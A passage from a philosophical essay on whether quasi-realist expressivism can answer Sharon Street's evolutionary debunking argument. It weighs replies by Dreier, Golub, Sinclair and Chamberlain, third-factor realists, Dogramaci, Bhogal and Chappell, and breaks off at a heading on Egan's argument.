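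Dreier supports the first premise by imagining a language that grows in stages. Suppose a community has words for wolves, rivers and the weather. Its members approve and disapprove of things, but they have no words to express this. A woman who sees a man take food from a child can only glare at him. We might ask how she knew that he took the food, but it would be odd to ask why her glare was accurate.

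The community then acquires the word "wrong". The woman can now say, "Taking food from children is wrong," which expresses what her glare expressed, but she can say it when the man isn't there. They next acquire the word "true", which lets her son say that everything his mother told him about stealing is true without repeating it all. Finally, people begin to say that stealing from children would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. On the internal reading, this still only expresses the disapproval they already had.

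By the end, these people sound like realists, since they say that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anybody thinks and that they know many of them. But Dreier challenges his opponent to say at which stage the problem appeared. None of the new words committed anyone to more than the original attitudes did. If nobody had to explain how the glare matched a moral fact, nobody should have to explain how the sentences that gradually replaced it match one.

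As for the second premise, Dreier thinks the only possible challenges to the original attitudes are moral ones. Someone might ask the woman to justify her glare, or even her whole outlook on life, and she would answer by pointing to the hungry child or to other things she cares about.

This is an ingenious argument, but according to Sinclair and Chamberlain, Dreier was not entirely happy with it. He thought he still had to explain why quasi-realists escape a problem that realists face, even though both end up saying the same things. He tentatively suggested that quasi-realists escape it because expressivists can say what it is to have a moral thought without mentioning moral facts. Golub, in *Expressivism and realist explanations*, denies that expressivists and realists need to disagree about explanation. In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier no longer looks for a single correct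 way to distinguish quasi-realism from realism and allows that different ways suit different purposes.

### Whether the attitudes faced the problem from the start

Golub accepts Dreier's first premise and rejects his second. He argues that if minimalism is correct, the woman's disapproval was a belief that taking food from children is wrong, even before she could put it into words. To have the attitude was to believe something true, so we can ask why the community's attitudes were mostly true. On this view, quasi-realists faced this problem before they began to talk like realists, and talking that way only made it easier to notice.

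Minimalism may not be enough to show this. As Golub himself describes them, minimalist notions of truth and fact apply to any discourse with the grammar and logical discipline of assertion. At first the community has no such discourse about right and wrong, only glares. So a defender of Dreier could say that the glares became beliefs when people began to use sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", and that before then there was nothing that could be true.

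Golub attributes to Joshua Schechter an objection that does not depend on minimalism. In an unpublished paper, Schechter argues that even an old-fashioned expressivist, who denies that moral judgements are true or false, faces a reliability challenge if she admits that attitudes can be mistaken. If the woman could have glared at the wrong person, we can ask why people usually glare at those who deserve it. Cuneo also argues that expressivism makes the reliability challenge no easier to meet.

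Sinclair and Chamberlain strengthen the objection by distinguishing between having a moral attitude and endorsing it. To endorse an attitude is to consider it appropriate for oneself and for others in a similar situation. A man may feel contempt for people who stammer and also think that nobody should feel it. A woman may be convinced that she ought to be angry about an injustice but be too exhausted to feel it. Golub says that to adopt a moral attitude is to think it true, but Sinclair and Chamberlain think this applies only to endorsing one. Because people can have attitudes they do not endorse, it is a real question why the attitudes they have are mostly ones they would call true.

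Sinclair and Chamberlain explain endorsement in terms of attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes. Suppose a man disapproves of condemning people on hearsay, but his low opinion of a neighbour comes entirely from gossip. He would improve his set of attitudes by dropping that opinion, and improve it further by forming one based on what the neighbour actually did. To think an attitude appropriate is to think that it would belong to the set that resulted from making every possible such improvement. They say that people aim at membership of this ideal set when they make moral judgements, but they do not define moral truth as membership of it. This leaves open whether our present attitudes, or even those we would reach by careful reflection, belong to the set.

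This distinction shows where Dreier's argument goes wrong. If the people in his story can disapprove of their own reactions, they face the reliability challenge before they have any moral words. If they can only glare, they don't face it until they begin to criticise their own glares, which is a change in their attitudes and not just in their language. So Dreier may be right that new words cannot create the problem. But quasi-realists want to vindicate the moral practice of people who constantly criticise their own reactions, and those people face the problem whatever words they use.

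### Golub's answer

Golub thinks that quasi-realists can meet the challenge by asking what moral thinking is for. He relies on a thesis Blackburn and Gibbard have long defended, that moral concepts do not have the function of tracking facts of any kind, moral or otherwise. On one theory, a thing's functions are the effects that explain why things of its kind exist and spread. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Similarly, our ancestors' beliefs about temperature were useful because they varied with the temperature. According to expressivists, moral thinking spread because it steadied people's attitudes and helped them co-ordinate. Golub thinks the thesis should hold on whatever turns out to be the best naturalistic account of representation, and he does not want it to depend on this theory of function.

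Golub argues that if moral thinking does not function to track anything, we should not demand the kind of explanation we expect of thinking that does. We are used to explaining accurate beliefs by tracing a causal path from the facts to the believer. When we find no such path from wrongness to our belief that cruelty is wrong, we feel that something is missing. He thinks this feeling comes from applying to morality a standard that belongs to perception.

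His contrast with astrology helps show what the thesis adds. There are no astrological facts to cause anyone's astrological beliefs. But Golub finds it plausible that astrological concepts come from mental mechanisms whose function is to track something, such as those for detecting agents or identifying the causes of natural events. Suppose an astrologer says that her temperament leads her to believe that Mars causes quarrels, that Mars does cause quarrels, and that her temperament is therefore a good guide to the planets. We can reasonably ask her how Mars affected her temperament, whereas a person who condemns cruelty does not have to explain how its wrongness affected her.

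The quasi-realist must still explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true, and Golub thinks she can. She may say that people tend to reach moral truths when they attend to the relevant facts, deliberate carefully and are free of harmful biases, or when they have had a good upbringing. She may also appeal to evolution. Natural selection left us with tendencies to disvalue pain and to value reciprocity. Since pain is bad and reciprocity is good, people who start with these tendencies will get a great deal right, including much that their ancestors never considered, such as the need for anaesthetics.

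This is better than the student's list, because a few links between our starting tendencies and moral truth account for many later successes. But we may still ask why those tendencies match the truth. Golub accepts that quasi-realists have no deeper explanation, but thinks they don't need one.

Golub considers the worry that our moral beliefs match the moral truths only by luck. Philosophers often test for luck by asking whether a belief would still have been true if the facts, or the belief itself, had been slightly different. Golub says that if reciprocity is good, it is necessarily good, so there is no nearby possibility in which we value it but it is worthless. He adds that we could not easily have had very different values, because the creatures most like us share our evolutionary history. He also doubts that an explanation has to rule out luck. Doctors can explain a patient's paresis,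 a late effect of syphilis on the brain, by citing his untreated syphilis, although only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis.

The argument from nearby possibilities is correct about those possibilities, but Street had more distant ones in mind. She compares our values with every coherent set that a creature might have had. Hopster (2019), in *Striking Coincidences*, argues that the success of her challenge to realists depends on which judgements we count as ones we could have endorsed. It is not very surprising that we got so much right if we count only the judgements of creatures with nearly the same history as ours, but it seems astonishing if we count all the coherent ones.

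The thesis about function also doesn't obviously remove the need for a deeper explanation, because a match between two things can call for explanation even when neither has the function of tracking the other. Suppose all of a child's favourite numbers turn out to be prime. Her enjoyment of them does not have the function of detecting primes, but we would certainly want to know why she likes exactly those numbers.

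Golub could reply that we can identify primes without consulting the child, so the child's favourite numbers and the primes are two things we know about separately and then find to match. We can't identify wrong acts without consulting our own moral attitudes. When Ben says that his evolved dislike of cruelty fits the truth, he is endorsing his own attitude, not checking it against a separate list of wrong acts. This is a good reply, and it explains why the match seems less mysterious to Ben than the child's favourite numbers do. But Ben also believes that cruelty would have been wrong even if he had evolved to enjoy it, so he has to admit that a creature that evolved to enjoy cruelty would find the apparent match between its own attitudes and the truth equally unmysterious.

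### Whether Golub's explanation would satisfy Street

Golub's explanation would not satisfy Street. It has the same form as Ben's argument about survival, since the biology explains how we got things right only when combined with our approval of reciprocity. Golub can rely on that approval in answering the reliability challenge, which starts from the premise that our values are mostly sound. Street does not grant that premise when she asks whether evolution was likely to lead us to independent moral truth.

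She would also point out that her constructivism explains what Golub leaves unexplained, because it makes a person's reasons depend on that person's values. Golub answers that a theory gains nothing by explaining something that only seemed to need explaining because we were modelling morality on perception. The strength of this answer depends on the strength of his case for giving up the deeper demand. The example of the child and her prime numbers suggests that people can make such a demand without thinking of perception.

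In a later statement of his research plans, Golub is less confident of this kind of explanation. He says that when non-naturalist realists use it, it arguably begs the question against an evolutionary debunker and leaves important connections between our psychology and the moral truth as brute facts. He proposes instead to combine expressivism with the view that moral properties are identical to natural properties. Our ancestors could then have come to value reciprocity partly because they interacted with the natural property that is identical to goodness. He does not claim that natural selection favoured our values because they led to the truth. A naturalist who claims this and identifies goodness with something like promoting social cohesion seems to imply that sacrificing innocent people would be good whenever it promoted cohesion.

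In his 2017 paper, Golub had already doubted a similar proposal. Even if moral properties influenced our values, he wrote, other values would have co-ordinated people's behaviour equally well, so the influence doesn't explain why we ended up with ones that lead to the truth. Street's reply to naturalists also applies, since we would have to use our values to decide which natural property goodness is. On this proposal, moral properties helped shape our beliefs, but a debunker can still ask why we should trust ourselves to have identified them.

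### Beliefs we happen to hold and beliefs we reach carefully

Sinclair and Chamberlain agree with Golub that quasi-realists should not try to explain moral beliefs the way we explain perceptual beliefs, but they think he does not go far enough. They first separate two questions that the reliability challenge can raise.

A *content-focused* challenge is to explain why the moral beliefs we actually hold are mostly true. It requires us to assume that they are, which is a generous assumption about any society we know of. A *mechanism-focused* challenge is to explain why the beliefs that people form, or would form, by some specified method are mostly true. In a prejudiced town, most people's moral opinions may be false even though the few who reflect carefully usually reach the truth. We could then reject the assumption behind the content-focused challenge and still want to know why careful reflection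 works.

Sinclair and Chamberlain are interested in the method of well-informed, impartial reflection. Following Blackburn, they express the claim that needs explaining as a conditional: "Generally, if we do our stuff and end up believing that *p*, then *p*." "Our stuff" means reflecting in this way. The conditional is about what would generally happen, so it can be true even if careful people make some mistakes.

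Quasi-realists cannot give the easiest explanations of why our moral beliefs are mostly true. They can't say that careful reflection is infallible, because ordinary people think that even their most considered moral beliefs might be wrong. They can't say that reflecting on an act makes it right or wrong, since they deny that our attitudes have this power. And, as Street argued, they can't say that natural selection gave us a faculty for detecting moral truth.

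They may, however, use moral premises. Sinclair and Chamberlain defend this by looking more closely at perception. A woman can explain why she is usually right about the objects around her by saying that light from them reaches the rods and cones in her eyes. She needn't assume that there is a computer screen in front of her, but she does assume that she has eyes and that light affects them. She could not explain why her empirical beliefs in general are mostly true without relying on some of them. It would be unfair to hold moral beliefs to a higher standard by forbidding moral claims in the explanation of why they are mostly true.

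Their explanation has three steps. First, the moral features of things generally depend on certain non-moral features, such as a capacity to cause pleasure or pain or to help or hinder survival. Second, well-informed, impartial reflection generally makes us aware of those non-moral features. Third, when we become aware of them in this way, we generally form appropriate moral beliefs based on them. Such reflection therefore tends to produce true moral beliefs, because it makes us respond to the features that make those beliefs true.

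Schechter uses an example for another purpose that helps to show how this could work. A person who sees a pot of water on a hot stove can know that the water will boil, although it has not boiled yet and so its boiling cannot have caused her belief. She is right because she has noticed the heat, and the heat will make the water boil. Similarly, a person who condemns a beating notices the pain, and the pain makes the beating wrong, so she does not need to detect the wrongness. However, we can wait to see whether the water boils, whereas we have to use our moral judgement again to confirm that the pain makes the beating wrong.

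### Why careful people believe that promises should be kept

Sinclair and Chamberlain state their answer in general terms, so it helps to apply it to one belief. Suppose Nadia has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital on Thursday, and a friend then offers her a ticket for a concert that afternoon. She asks around and learns that the neighbour turned down a lift from his sister because he was counting on Nadia. If he misses the appointment, he will wait months for another. She also asks what she would think if two strangers were involved, so that her own wish to hear the concert doesn't get extra weight. She decides that she should drive him. After thinking about similar cases, she comes to believe that promises should generally be kept, because people make plans around them and suffer when others break them.

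The explanation of why Nadia got this right starts with the moral claim that promises should be kept because people rely on them. The other two claims are that people who find out the facts and consider everyone's interests usually notice this reliance, and that those who notice it usually come to believe, for that reason, that promises should be kept. If all this is correct, it is no accident that Nadia's method led her to a true belief. The same method should also usually lead to true beliefs about lying or theft if other people's trust and suffering matter there too.

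Quasi-realists can now make sense of a remark that only realists seemed able to explain: "Nadia believes that promises should be kept because they should be." According to Sinclair and Chamberlain, the speaker is picking out the non-moral feature that she thinks determines whether promises should be kept. If she thinks that feature is reliance, she means that people's reliance on promises explains Nadia's belief. A psychologist could test this explanation, which would be false if Nadia believed in keeping promises only because her father used to shout at her when she broke them. Her belief would still be true, but the fact that makes it true would have played no part in forming it.

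The explanation could fail in several ways. Careful reflection might not reveal what matters. Sinclair and Chamberlain mention the possibility that reflection obscures lived experience, and someone who has never depended on others may not understand what it is like to be let down. People might also notice the reliance and not care about it. Or the moral claim might be wrong. Suppose a man promises his dying brother, with nobody else present, that he will look after his grave. After the brother's death nobody is relying on the promise, yet many people think the man should keep it. If they are right, reliance is at most part of why promises should be kept, and anyone who thinks only about reliance will judge this case wrongly.

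Sinclair and Chamberlain count this fragility as an advantage over constructivism. If moral truths are whatever conclusions a certain kind of reflection would reach, then that kind of reflection cannot go wrong. They find it more plausible that any method of forming moral beliefs might turn out to be unreliable. A constructivist could reply that people often reflect badly and never find out what ideal reflection would conclude, but she would still have to hold that the ideal method is guaranteed to be reliable.

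Their answer improves on Golub's because it explains how our starting tendencies help. If a dislike of pain makes people attend to pain, and pain is what makes many acts wrong, then we can see why those who dislike pain are often right about which acts are wrong. But a similar question remains, because the new explanation does not show why the features that move us are the ones that matter, or why we respond to them appropriately. A sadist may be fully aware of his victim's pain and take it as a reason to continue. We count our own response as the appropriate one because we disapprove of cruelty, so the third step relies on a moral judgement as well as on psychology.

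Ann could give an explanation of the same form. Suppose she thinks a promise binds only if the other person can take revenge. She recommends cool reflection on who is dangerous. This generally makes people like her aware of who could harm them, and from that they generally form beliefs she considers appropriate. She too can say that her method makes people respond to the features that matter. Ben will say that her explanation fails at the first step, because a promise to a helpless person binds just as much, and she will say that his fails there too. Neither explanation helps us tell whether Ann or Ben is the reliable one, although meeting the reliability challenge did not require that.

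Sinclair and Chamberlain say that quasi-realists can offer no deeper explanation than theirs of why careful reflection works, and like Golub they think it a mistake to demand one. They claim to have answered the debunking arguments that assume quasi-realists cannot explain why careful moral beliefs are generally true. Street's argument against quasi-realists includes a premise like this, but she also requires that the explanation not assume that the values we ended up with are true. Nadia's explanation assumes that it matters whether people can rely on one another. She could give up that assumption if she came to see promises differently, as the case of the grave might lead her to do, but she would be relying on some of her other values when she did so.

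## Whether the same reply would work for realists

Blackburn and Gibbard let people use their moral beliefs to judge how evolution shaped them, which doesn't seem to require expressivism. Suppose Clare is a robust realist who shares all of Ben's moral views. Ben says that sympathy is good, that natural selection helped to make people sympathetic, and that it therefore pushed us towards a truth. Clare can say the same thing in the same words. If this is a good answer to Street when Ben gives it, it seems equally good when Clare does, and then Street has refuted neither of them. If it is a bad answer for Clare, Ben has to explain why he may use it.

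This parity objection is awkward for Blackburn, because he thinks Street's argument succeeds against robust realists. Berker, who defends realists against Street, says that Blackburn and Dreier in effect give the same kind of reply as several of Street's realist critics.

### Logs and survival

Street thinks that neither Ben nor Clare is entitled to this answer. Logs help explain why seeing logs was advantageous, but the value of survival does not help explain why valuing survival was advantageous. She concludes that we have some reason to trust our eyes but no comparable reason to trust our values.

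Blackburn agrees that she has found no such reason, but says she looked for one in the wrong place. He judges our values one at a time and never expected goodness to help explain why anyone survived.

Blackburn is right that quasi-realists should expect the contrast, since they deny that moral thought has the function of tracking facts. But he still needs to show that moral beliefs can be in good standing without the support that beliefs about logs have. The contrast shows at most that our evolutionary history is no evidence *for* our values, while Street needs to show that it counts against them.

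Realists have defended themselves in much the same way. Derek Parfit imagined a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We couldn't do it, but the clock might still be right. Street can fairly answer that we would stop trusting the clock if we learned that somebody had set it by rolling dice. Parfit's point and Street's answer apply equally to Clare and Ben.

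### Third-factor replies

In 2006 Street argued that realists who think evolution pushed us towards the truth must say that our ancestors left more descendants because they perceived moral truths. Berker points out that this does not follow, because evolution might have led us to true beliefs in some other way. Suppose a man tells a colleague on Monday that he is ill and intends to stay at home on Tuesday. She believes that he will be at home, and he is. His intention explains both her belief and his being at home, although neither of these caused the other.

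Realists who give a third-factor reply look for something that plays the part of this intention. They need a natural fact, *F*, that is related to a moral judgement in two ways:

- *F* helps to explain why making the judgement aided our ancestors' reproduction, and so why we make it.
- *F* helps to make the judgement true.

The first relation is causal, and the second is what people mean when they say that a kick is wrong because it hurts. The moral truth itself therefore doesn't have to cause anything. Robert Nozick suggested such an explanation in 1981, and David Enoch later based one on the premise that survival is good.

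In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously than others did, and left more descendants who enjoyed them too. We also tend to judge that the things we enjoy are good. If pleasure is usually good, those judgements are mostly true, because the things are pleasant. Evolution did not have to detect any value in food, because making eating pleasant both made it good for us and led us to think so.

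Skarsaune argues that realists are safe whether or not this premise is true, so Street doesn't have to accept it. If it is true, evolution has pushed us towards the truth over a large part of life. If it is false, then we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that people who love opera have more reason to go than people who hate it, and that army cooks have reason to make the food tasty. Many of our evaluative beliefs would then be false, so it is no objection to realism that realists would have to call them false. But someone who fears that evolution misled us wants to know whether the premise is true, and she cannot find out from this argument.

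The premise also covers only part of morality. Evolution seems to have given us other tendencies, such as taking revenge and treating outsiders worse, that do not obviously work through pleasure. Skarsaune replies that these have less influence on what we believe, since Christian ethics rejects revenge and most people he knows reject the bias against outsiders. But a bias that people reject in principle may still affect many of their judgements.

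Street had anticipated the appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it is unreflectively inclined to avoid it, so the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude. Skarsaune answers that she fails to distinguish four states: disliking a sensation, being moved to avoid it, believing that one has reason to avoid it, and believing that it is bad. Animals without concepts can feel pain, so pain can't require either belief. And realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel accept that pain involves dislike or aversion. But according to Schafer, such realists insist that our reactions to pain do not explain the basic truth that pain is bad, although every pain is a state of somebody's mind. Clare can therefore appeal to pain without giving up her realism.

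Quasi-realists already explain some moral beliefs in this way. When Nadia reflects on her promise to her neighbour, his reliance on it leads her to believe that she should keep it, and also makes that belief true. Clare could give the same explanation.

### The charge of begging the question

Street has two objections to third-factor replies. The first is that evolution also shaped Clare's judgement that pain is bad, so Street can ask how evolution is related to the truth of that judgement. The second is that the reply is "trivially question-begging", because Clare tries to explain why our values match the moral truth by starting from the assumption that one of our values is true. Mähringer (2023), in *Reason monolithism*, agrees with the second objection. If Enoch may simply assume that moral truth has to do with survival, he can easily explain why creatures selected for survival believe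 moral truths.

Berker thinks Street has moved from one argument to another at this point. Her original question was whether evolution pushed our judgements towards the truth. Clare can answer it by taking the judgements one at a time, and she doesn't need the same explanation for all of them. She may decide that evolution misled us about some things, such as, Berker suggests, the belief that incest is inherently wrong. She may say that it led us to the truth about pain by way of a third factor. Other true judgements may come from a general ability to reason that evolution favoured for different purposes.

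Street's second argument begins when she forbids Clare to rely on any of her values, and it raises the general problem of relying on our basic ways of forming judgements. Berker observes that this problem would remain if all the evidence for evolution turned out to be a hoax, or if we had come into existence five minutes ago. The problem even affects Street's explanation of how we came to see logs. She asks how likely it is that we hit on the right moral truths out of all the conceivable ones. Someone could likewise ask how likely it is that, out of all the conceivable ways for causes to work, we are right about causation when we say that logs make people fall.

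Dogramaci (2016), in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, tries to state the charge of begging the question in its best form before answering it. He takes from Gibbard the idea of a trivial vindication, in which a person asserts that *p* and then explains what caused her to believe that *p*. Anybody can do this for any belief. In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard suggested that knowledge in a strict sense requires something deeper, and that moral beliefs lack it. Dogramaci turns this into a test. An explanation of a method's reliability is inadequate if it uses the method to supply premises that imply, by themselves, most of what the method leads us to believe. (He adds a clause to exempt deductive logic, because logical truths follow from any premises at all.)

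A realist might offer this explanation of why her moral beliefs are reliable:

1. My ancestors' way of forming moral beliefs helped them to survive.
2. If it helped them to survive, it was reliable.
3. If theirs was reliable, so is mine.

Street and Gibbard would ask her to defend the claim that a way of forming moral beliefs was reliable if it helped people survive. She can say that it must have produced life-affirming beliefs, such as that we ought to look after our children, and that such beliefs are mostly true. But most of her own moral beliefs are of this kind, so she has asserted most of what she believes, and her explanation fails the test. Dogramaci allows that an explanation of why perception is reliable may pass. A biologist who argues that our eyes are reliable may need only a limited set of observations, such as of ancient remains, which do not imply most of what people see.

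Dogramaci then applies the test to prediction. Our ancestors' way of making predictions helped them survive, and it must have been reliable for them, because people who could not tell which berries were poisonous tended to die. It does not follow that the same method will be reliable for us unless nature goes on behaving as it did then. Our belief that it will is based on induction, and implies that most of our inductive inferences are sound. So the explanation of why induction is reliable fails the test too. It would be absurd to stop trusting induction for this reason. Dogramaci concludes that we may keep our moral beliefs as well, either because we need no adequate explanation of our reliability, or because the realist's explanation is adequate after all.

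He thinks the debunkers' best reply is that we may assume the uniformity of nature without argument, but not that useful moral beliefs are reliable. He concedes that the moral assumption is less obvious, but thinks a realist may still make it if she finds it more plausible than the falsity of realism. This will satisfy few people other than those already strongly drawn to realism.

The comparison with induction is more persuasive. Ann is like someone who always expects the future to be unlike the past, and who takes each failed prediction as a sign that the next will succeed. This person may be consistent, and we cannot refute them without relying on induction, but we don't conclude that our own predictions are worthless. A realist and a quasi-realist can both use this defence, because it concerns what we may rely on in an explanation, not what moral facts are.

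### Whether a coincidence remains

A person may be entitled to assume that our moral beliefs are mostly true and still find it surprising that they are. Bhogal's *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* gives an argument of this sort. If robust realism is true, the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truths is a big coincidence. We have reason to reject theories that imply big coincidences. So we have reason to reject either robust realism or the belief that there is a match. Because Bhogal's objection is to the coincidence, he lets realists assume that the match exists when they try to explain it, so they don't beg the question by doing so.

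A third factor seems to remove the coincidence by giving our beliefs and the moral truths a common explanation. Bhogal denies that a common explanation is always enough. Suppose two people toss fair coins in their own houses every day, and the coins always land the same way. The state of the universe at the Big Bang helps to explain every toss, but the match is still a coincidence. In another example, a boy throws two balls that collide in mid-air, land on different balconies, and each strike the high A on a piano. The collision explains both notes, but it is a coincidence that they are the same.

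Physicists also worry about matches that have a common cause. The background radiation that fills the universe has almost the same temperature everywhere. According to versions of the Big Bang theory without rapid early inflation, some regions of the universe have always been too far apart to affect one another. The early state of the universe explains the temperature in each region, but physicists still took the unexplained match between them as a strong reason to reject those versions.

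Other common explanations do remove a coincidence. If a woman tells a friend she intends to go to a concert, it is no coincidence that he correctly believes she is there. Bhogal thinks third factors are more like the collision than like the woman's intention. We can test this by imagining a different common cause. If the woman had intended to stay at home, her friend would have believed that and still been right, whereas if the balls had collided at a slightly different angle, they would probably have struck different notes.

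The appeal to pleasure does fairly well on this test. If evolution had made us enjoy different foods, those foods would have been good for us and we would have thought so. But evolution might have produced creatures who thought suffering was good, however much they disliked it, and the realist has to say that they would have been wrong. Skarsaune has therefore reduced many matches to one, between our beliefs about pleasure and pain and the truth about them. Clare still has to explain that match. So does Ben, who also thinks that pain would have been bad even if we had evolved to think otherwise.

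### The lottery

Street compares the realist to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery when her only reason for thinking so is that she bought a ticket. Each ticket stands for a coherent set of values. Street treats these sets as equally likely to be correct, so she thinks realists should conclude that ours is almost certainly wrong.

We can see what this argument requires by putting numbers to it. Let *T* be the claim that our values are mostly correct, and *E* the fact that evolution gave us these values. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of *T* given *E* is

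P(*T* | *E*) = P(*E* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*E* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*E* | not-*T*) P(not-*T*)].

On Street's account, evolution was just as likely to give us these values if they were mistaken as if they were correct. Say that the probability was 0.2 either way. If the starting probability of *T* is 1 in 1,000, the result is

(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999) = 0.001.

If the starting probability is 0.9, the result is

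(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The same happens with any figure in place of 0.2, because evidence that is equally likely whether or not a belief is true leaves the belief's probability unchanged. Street therefore cannot get the low probability from evolution and has to assume it from the start.

Beliefs about logs are different, because people are much more likely to seem to see a log when there is one. Suppose the probability of seeming to see a log is 0.99 if a log is there and 0.01 if it is not. A walker who thought the probability of a log on the path was 0.1 should raise it to about 0.92 when she seems to see one. Street is right that logs and values differ, but the difference does not change the probability that our values are correct.

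The philosopher Richard Chappell, who defends realism, objects to the low starting figure. We give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know the draw is random, and we should match our confidence to the chances we know about. But the moral truth wasn't chosen at random. Chappell thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good, and he sees nothing in Street's argument that should change his mind. He admits that he is lucky to have roughly the right values, but he doesn't think this luck is a reason to distrust them, just as narrowly escaping brainwashing gives a woman no reason to distrust the beliefs she has now.

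Street might say that Chappell ought to treat all coherent sets of values as equally likely, whatever he thinks. Chappell answers that she would then be relying on a normative truth independent of his attitudes, which is the kind of truth she is arguing against. She could reply that she is only holding realists to standards they already accept. That is fair in general, but Chappell does not accept this standard.

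Chappell's defence has a weak point, though, because he can keep the figure of 0.9 only if it really was his starting point. In the example of the hypnotist, Ann was sure that the butler had killed the colonel. Suppose she began by giving each of ten suspects a probability of 0.1, and became confident only because the butler seemed guilty to her. When she learns that the hypnotist would have made him seem guilty whether or not he was, she has to go back to 0.1. Similarly, if Chappell is confident that pain is bad because he treated the fact that it seems bad to him as evidence, he must give up whatever confidence he gained from it.

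Schafer gives a reason why the moral case may differ from the hypnotist's. In an example he takes from Dustin Locke, Martians brainwash Jack into believing that protons cause certain streaks, because they like the sound of the word "proton". Jack should stop trusting this belief when he finds out. According to Schafer, that is because Jack already knows a great deal about how people come to be reliable on such subjects. We have no similar knowledge about morality unless we may use our moral beliefs to acquire it, and those beliefs will often support the conclusion that we are reliable. Schafer also thinks that debunkers must allow us the same initial trust in our moral faculties as in our other ones, or they will be assuming from the start that realists are wrong.

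This shows that Street has not forced Clare to accept the odds of a lottery, but not that Clare's confidence is correct. Ann may begin with a probability of 0.9 for her own values, and considering her evolutionary history will not change it either. Since her values are opposed to Clare's, at most one of them can be mostly right. They can use Bayes's theorem to work out how far to change their probabilities, but not which probabilities to begin with. The same is true of Ben and Ann.

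### What could still separate the two views

Clare has been able to copy each of Ben's replies. If quasi-realists want the evolutionary argument to succeed against her and fail against them, they must point to something that the two sides believe differently. They could try any of the following:

- **What a moral judgement is.** Ben's theory of judgement does not need the irreducible facts that Clare thinks people are trying to describe. This makes it simpler, but he still believes that people are right to disapprove of cruelty and would have been mistaken to approve of it.
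- **Where moral confidence comes from.** If Clare treats her moral feelings as evidence, she loses that evidence on learning that she would have had them anyway. Ben does not treat his disapproval as evidence of something else, because for him disapproving of cruelty just is believing that it is wrong. This is a real advantage over realists who rely on intuition as a kind of perception. It is no advantage over a realist who, like Chappell, simply starts out confident.
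- **How much "independent" means.** Ben can say that he never meant to claim metaphysical independence, as Clare does. He then has less to explain, but he has also claimed less.

These differences are even smaller between Ben and a relaxed realist, who believes in independent truths about reasons but doesn't think that we detect them. T. M. Scanlon, who holds such a view, takes reasons to be ordinary facts that stand in a certain relation to people. For example, the sharpness of a blade is a reason for a cook not to touch its edge. He writes the relation as *R*(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*), meaning that the fact *p* is a reason for the person *x*, in conditions *c*, to have the attitude or do the action *a*. The cook doesn't need to perceive anything besides the blade and its effect on fingers. She finds out whether she has a reason by thinking about it in the right way, just as people find out about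 physical objects by observing them.

Mähringer accepts that Scanlon escapes Street's dilemma, because he doesn't say that evolution tracked anything. But she poses a new dilemma for him, based on the possibility that different creatures evolved to reason differently. He can say that truths about reasons are independent of what anyone believes or wants, but only from the perspective of a particular kind of reasoner. That is less than most realists hope for. To claim more, Mähringer argues, he must accept "reason monolithism", the idea that the faculty of reason can take only one form, so that every species, culture or individual that acquired it would reach the same conclusions. She thinks this is as hard to reconcile with science as the idea that evolution tracked moral truth. Nature might produce many different capacities for dealing with a complicated environment, and we have no reason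 to expect creatures with different capacities to agree about what counts as a reason.

Scanlon could answer that creatures who reason differently may simply be reasoning badly. But he would then have to explain why our way of reasoning is the right one, and Street could ask how evolution happened to give it to us. Ben does not need reason monolithism, because he doesn't claim that everyone who reasoned well would agree with him. He can admit that Ann is as consistent, well informed and imaginative as he is, and still say she is wrong about kicking dogs. Clare can say this too, since she thinks the facts about cruelty hold whether or not good reasoners would discover them. But she then needs the irreducible facts that Scanlon was trying to avoid, whereas Ben needs only his opposition to cruelty.

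## Whether quasi-realists can think their own deepest values mistaken

Ben can say that Ann is wrong about kicking dogs even if she is as consistent and well informed as he is. For Street's argument to work, he must be able to say the same about himself. She concludes that we are probably hopeless at recognising moral truth, and she means that our errors would survive all the reflection we could do, because she holds that reflection can't correct bad starting values. Ordinary moral mistakes are not enough for this conclusion, since people can hope to discover them by thinking harder.

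A quasi-realist who can't make sense of being mistaken in this way can't believe Street's conclusion, and so seems to escape her argument. But he also seems to say that his deepest values could not be wrong, which is awkward for someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong whatever anybody felt about it.

### Doubt as the thought of a better sensibility

Quasi-realists can easily explain what it is for Ben to think that Ann is mistaken: he disagrees with her. It is harder to explain how he can doubt his own view, since he can't disagree with what he now thinks. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that minimalism does not help. If someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong adds that this is a fact, she is only repeating her view, which doesn't explain what she is thinking when she wonders whether it is false. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*,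 compares moral self-doubt with doubting that grass is green. Someone who doubts her belief about the grass thinks it may not represent the grass accurately. An expressivist can't say the same about her disapproval of stealing, because she doesn't think that disapproval represents how things are.

Blackburn gave the best-known answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people lack these qualities to some degree and have bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he says "I may be wrong", he means that an improved version of his sensibility would reject the belief. Suppose Ben eats meat and sees nothing wrong with it, but has never been inside a slaughterhouse and suspects he avoids finding out what happens there. On Blackburn's account, if Ben doubts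 his view, he is thinking that he might change his mind if he knew more and stopped looking away.

This account describes what people think when they doubt themselves, but Blackburn treats what makes a moral belief false as a question for ethics.

Bex-Priestley explains improvement by imagining a hall of possible observers, arranged by how informed and how sensitive they are. Ben most admires one of them, Irene, and would like to know whether she agrees with him. But Irene may think that she could do better. If she admires Jon, then Ben should care about Jon's opinion too, and so on until he reaches somebody who would change nothing about herself. If the series goes on for ever instead, Ben needs there to be a point after which nobody rejects his belief. If it goes round in a circle, he should trust whatever everyone in the circle agrees on.

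### Egan's argument

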